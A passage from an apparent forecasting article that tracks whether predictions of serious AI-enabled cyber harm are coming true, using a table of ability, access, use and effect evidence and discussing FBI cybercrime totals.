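Every week since September, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked four leading models to estimate the probability of serious AI-related harm, including from cyber incidents (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Readers can check whether these estimates change after the next official warning, though the models may react to the same headlines as everyone else.

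By December 2026, less than halfway to the deadline, the four sample forecasts stood as follows.

| Stage | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Met | GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, in all 12 runs |
| Access | Unknown | In October GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from between mid-March and mid-April, which is too imprecise to rank it against Mythos |
| Use | Met | Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days |
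| Effect | Unknown | British incident counts conflict, and the FBI has not published its total for 2026 |

The table would have been less dramatic with a three-month deadline, because the Vapor Panda campaign began almost four months after the June statement and AISI announced the Zero Energy results more than five months after it.

A tester could settle the access forecast now by running GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same tasks, but the FBI's total will not exist until 2027. Until then, GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests watching for AI-written code in malware samples and for criminals discussing AI tools on their forums.

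The effect forecast could also come true for a reason unrelated to AI. LB.ua reported that hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, but did not explain what part AI played. If the FBI counted the whole theft, the theft would account for about 60% of the $10 billion rise the forecast needs. Whoever checks the total in 2027 should also work out whether it would have reached $31 billion without the theft.
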